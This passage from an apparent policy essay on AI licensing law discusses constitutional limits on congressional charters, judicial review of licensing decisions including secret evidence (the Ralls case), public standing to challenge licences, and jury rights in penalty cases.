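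Jayapal's charters would be subject to another constitutional limit. In 1983 the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot take legally binding action in a particular case by a vote of one chamber. Any charter Congress granted would have to pass both houses and go to the president, who could veto it. Having the new authority grant every charter would be simpler.

### Judicial review

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, judges can overturn most federal agencies' decisions if they are arbitrary or unsupported by the evidence, and can order an agency to act if it has unreasonably delayed. Congress exempted export controls from most of this review in the 2018 act. In June 2026, Anthropic could still have argued that the government had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, but it would have had more difficulty challenging the evidence that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were dangerous.

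A licensing statute should provide ordinary judicial review, with special handling for secret evidence. Courts already have a model in the Ralls case. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to give up wind farms near a naval training site in Oregon. In 2014 a federal appeals court ruled that the company had a right to see and answer the unclassified evidence, even though courts could not review the president's final judgement about national security. An AI developer could likewise receive an unclassified summary, while a judge privately examined details that would help an attacker.

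Members of the public would have much less access to the courts. In June 2025 the Supreme Court ruled that Texas could not challenge an NRC licence for storing nuclear waste, because it had not become a party to the licensing proceeding. A citizen who objected to Calder's licence would face the same obstacle and also have to show that the training run threatened her in particular. Congress could partly solve this by making the public advocate suggested earlier a party to every major application.

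An AI regulator should be able to issue urgent orders itself but should sue for serious penalties in an ordinary federal court. In 2024 the Supreme Court held that people accused of securities fraud are entitled to a jury when the Securities and Exchange Commission seeks civil penalties, so the agency cannot impose those penalties through its own judges. Lower courts are still working out how far the ruling extends, but a company facing a large AI fine would certainly rely on it.
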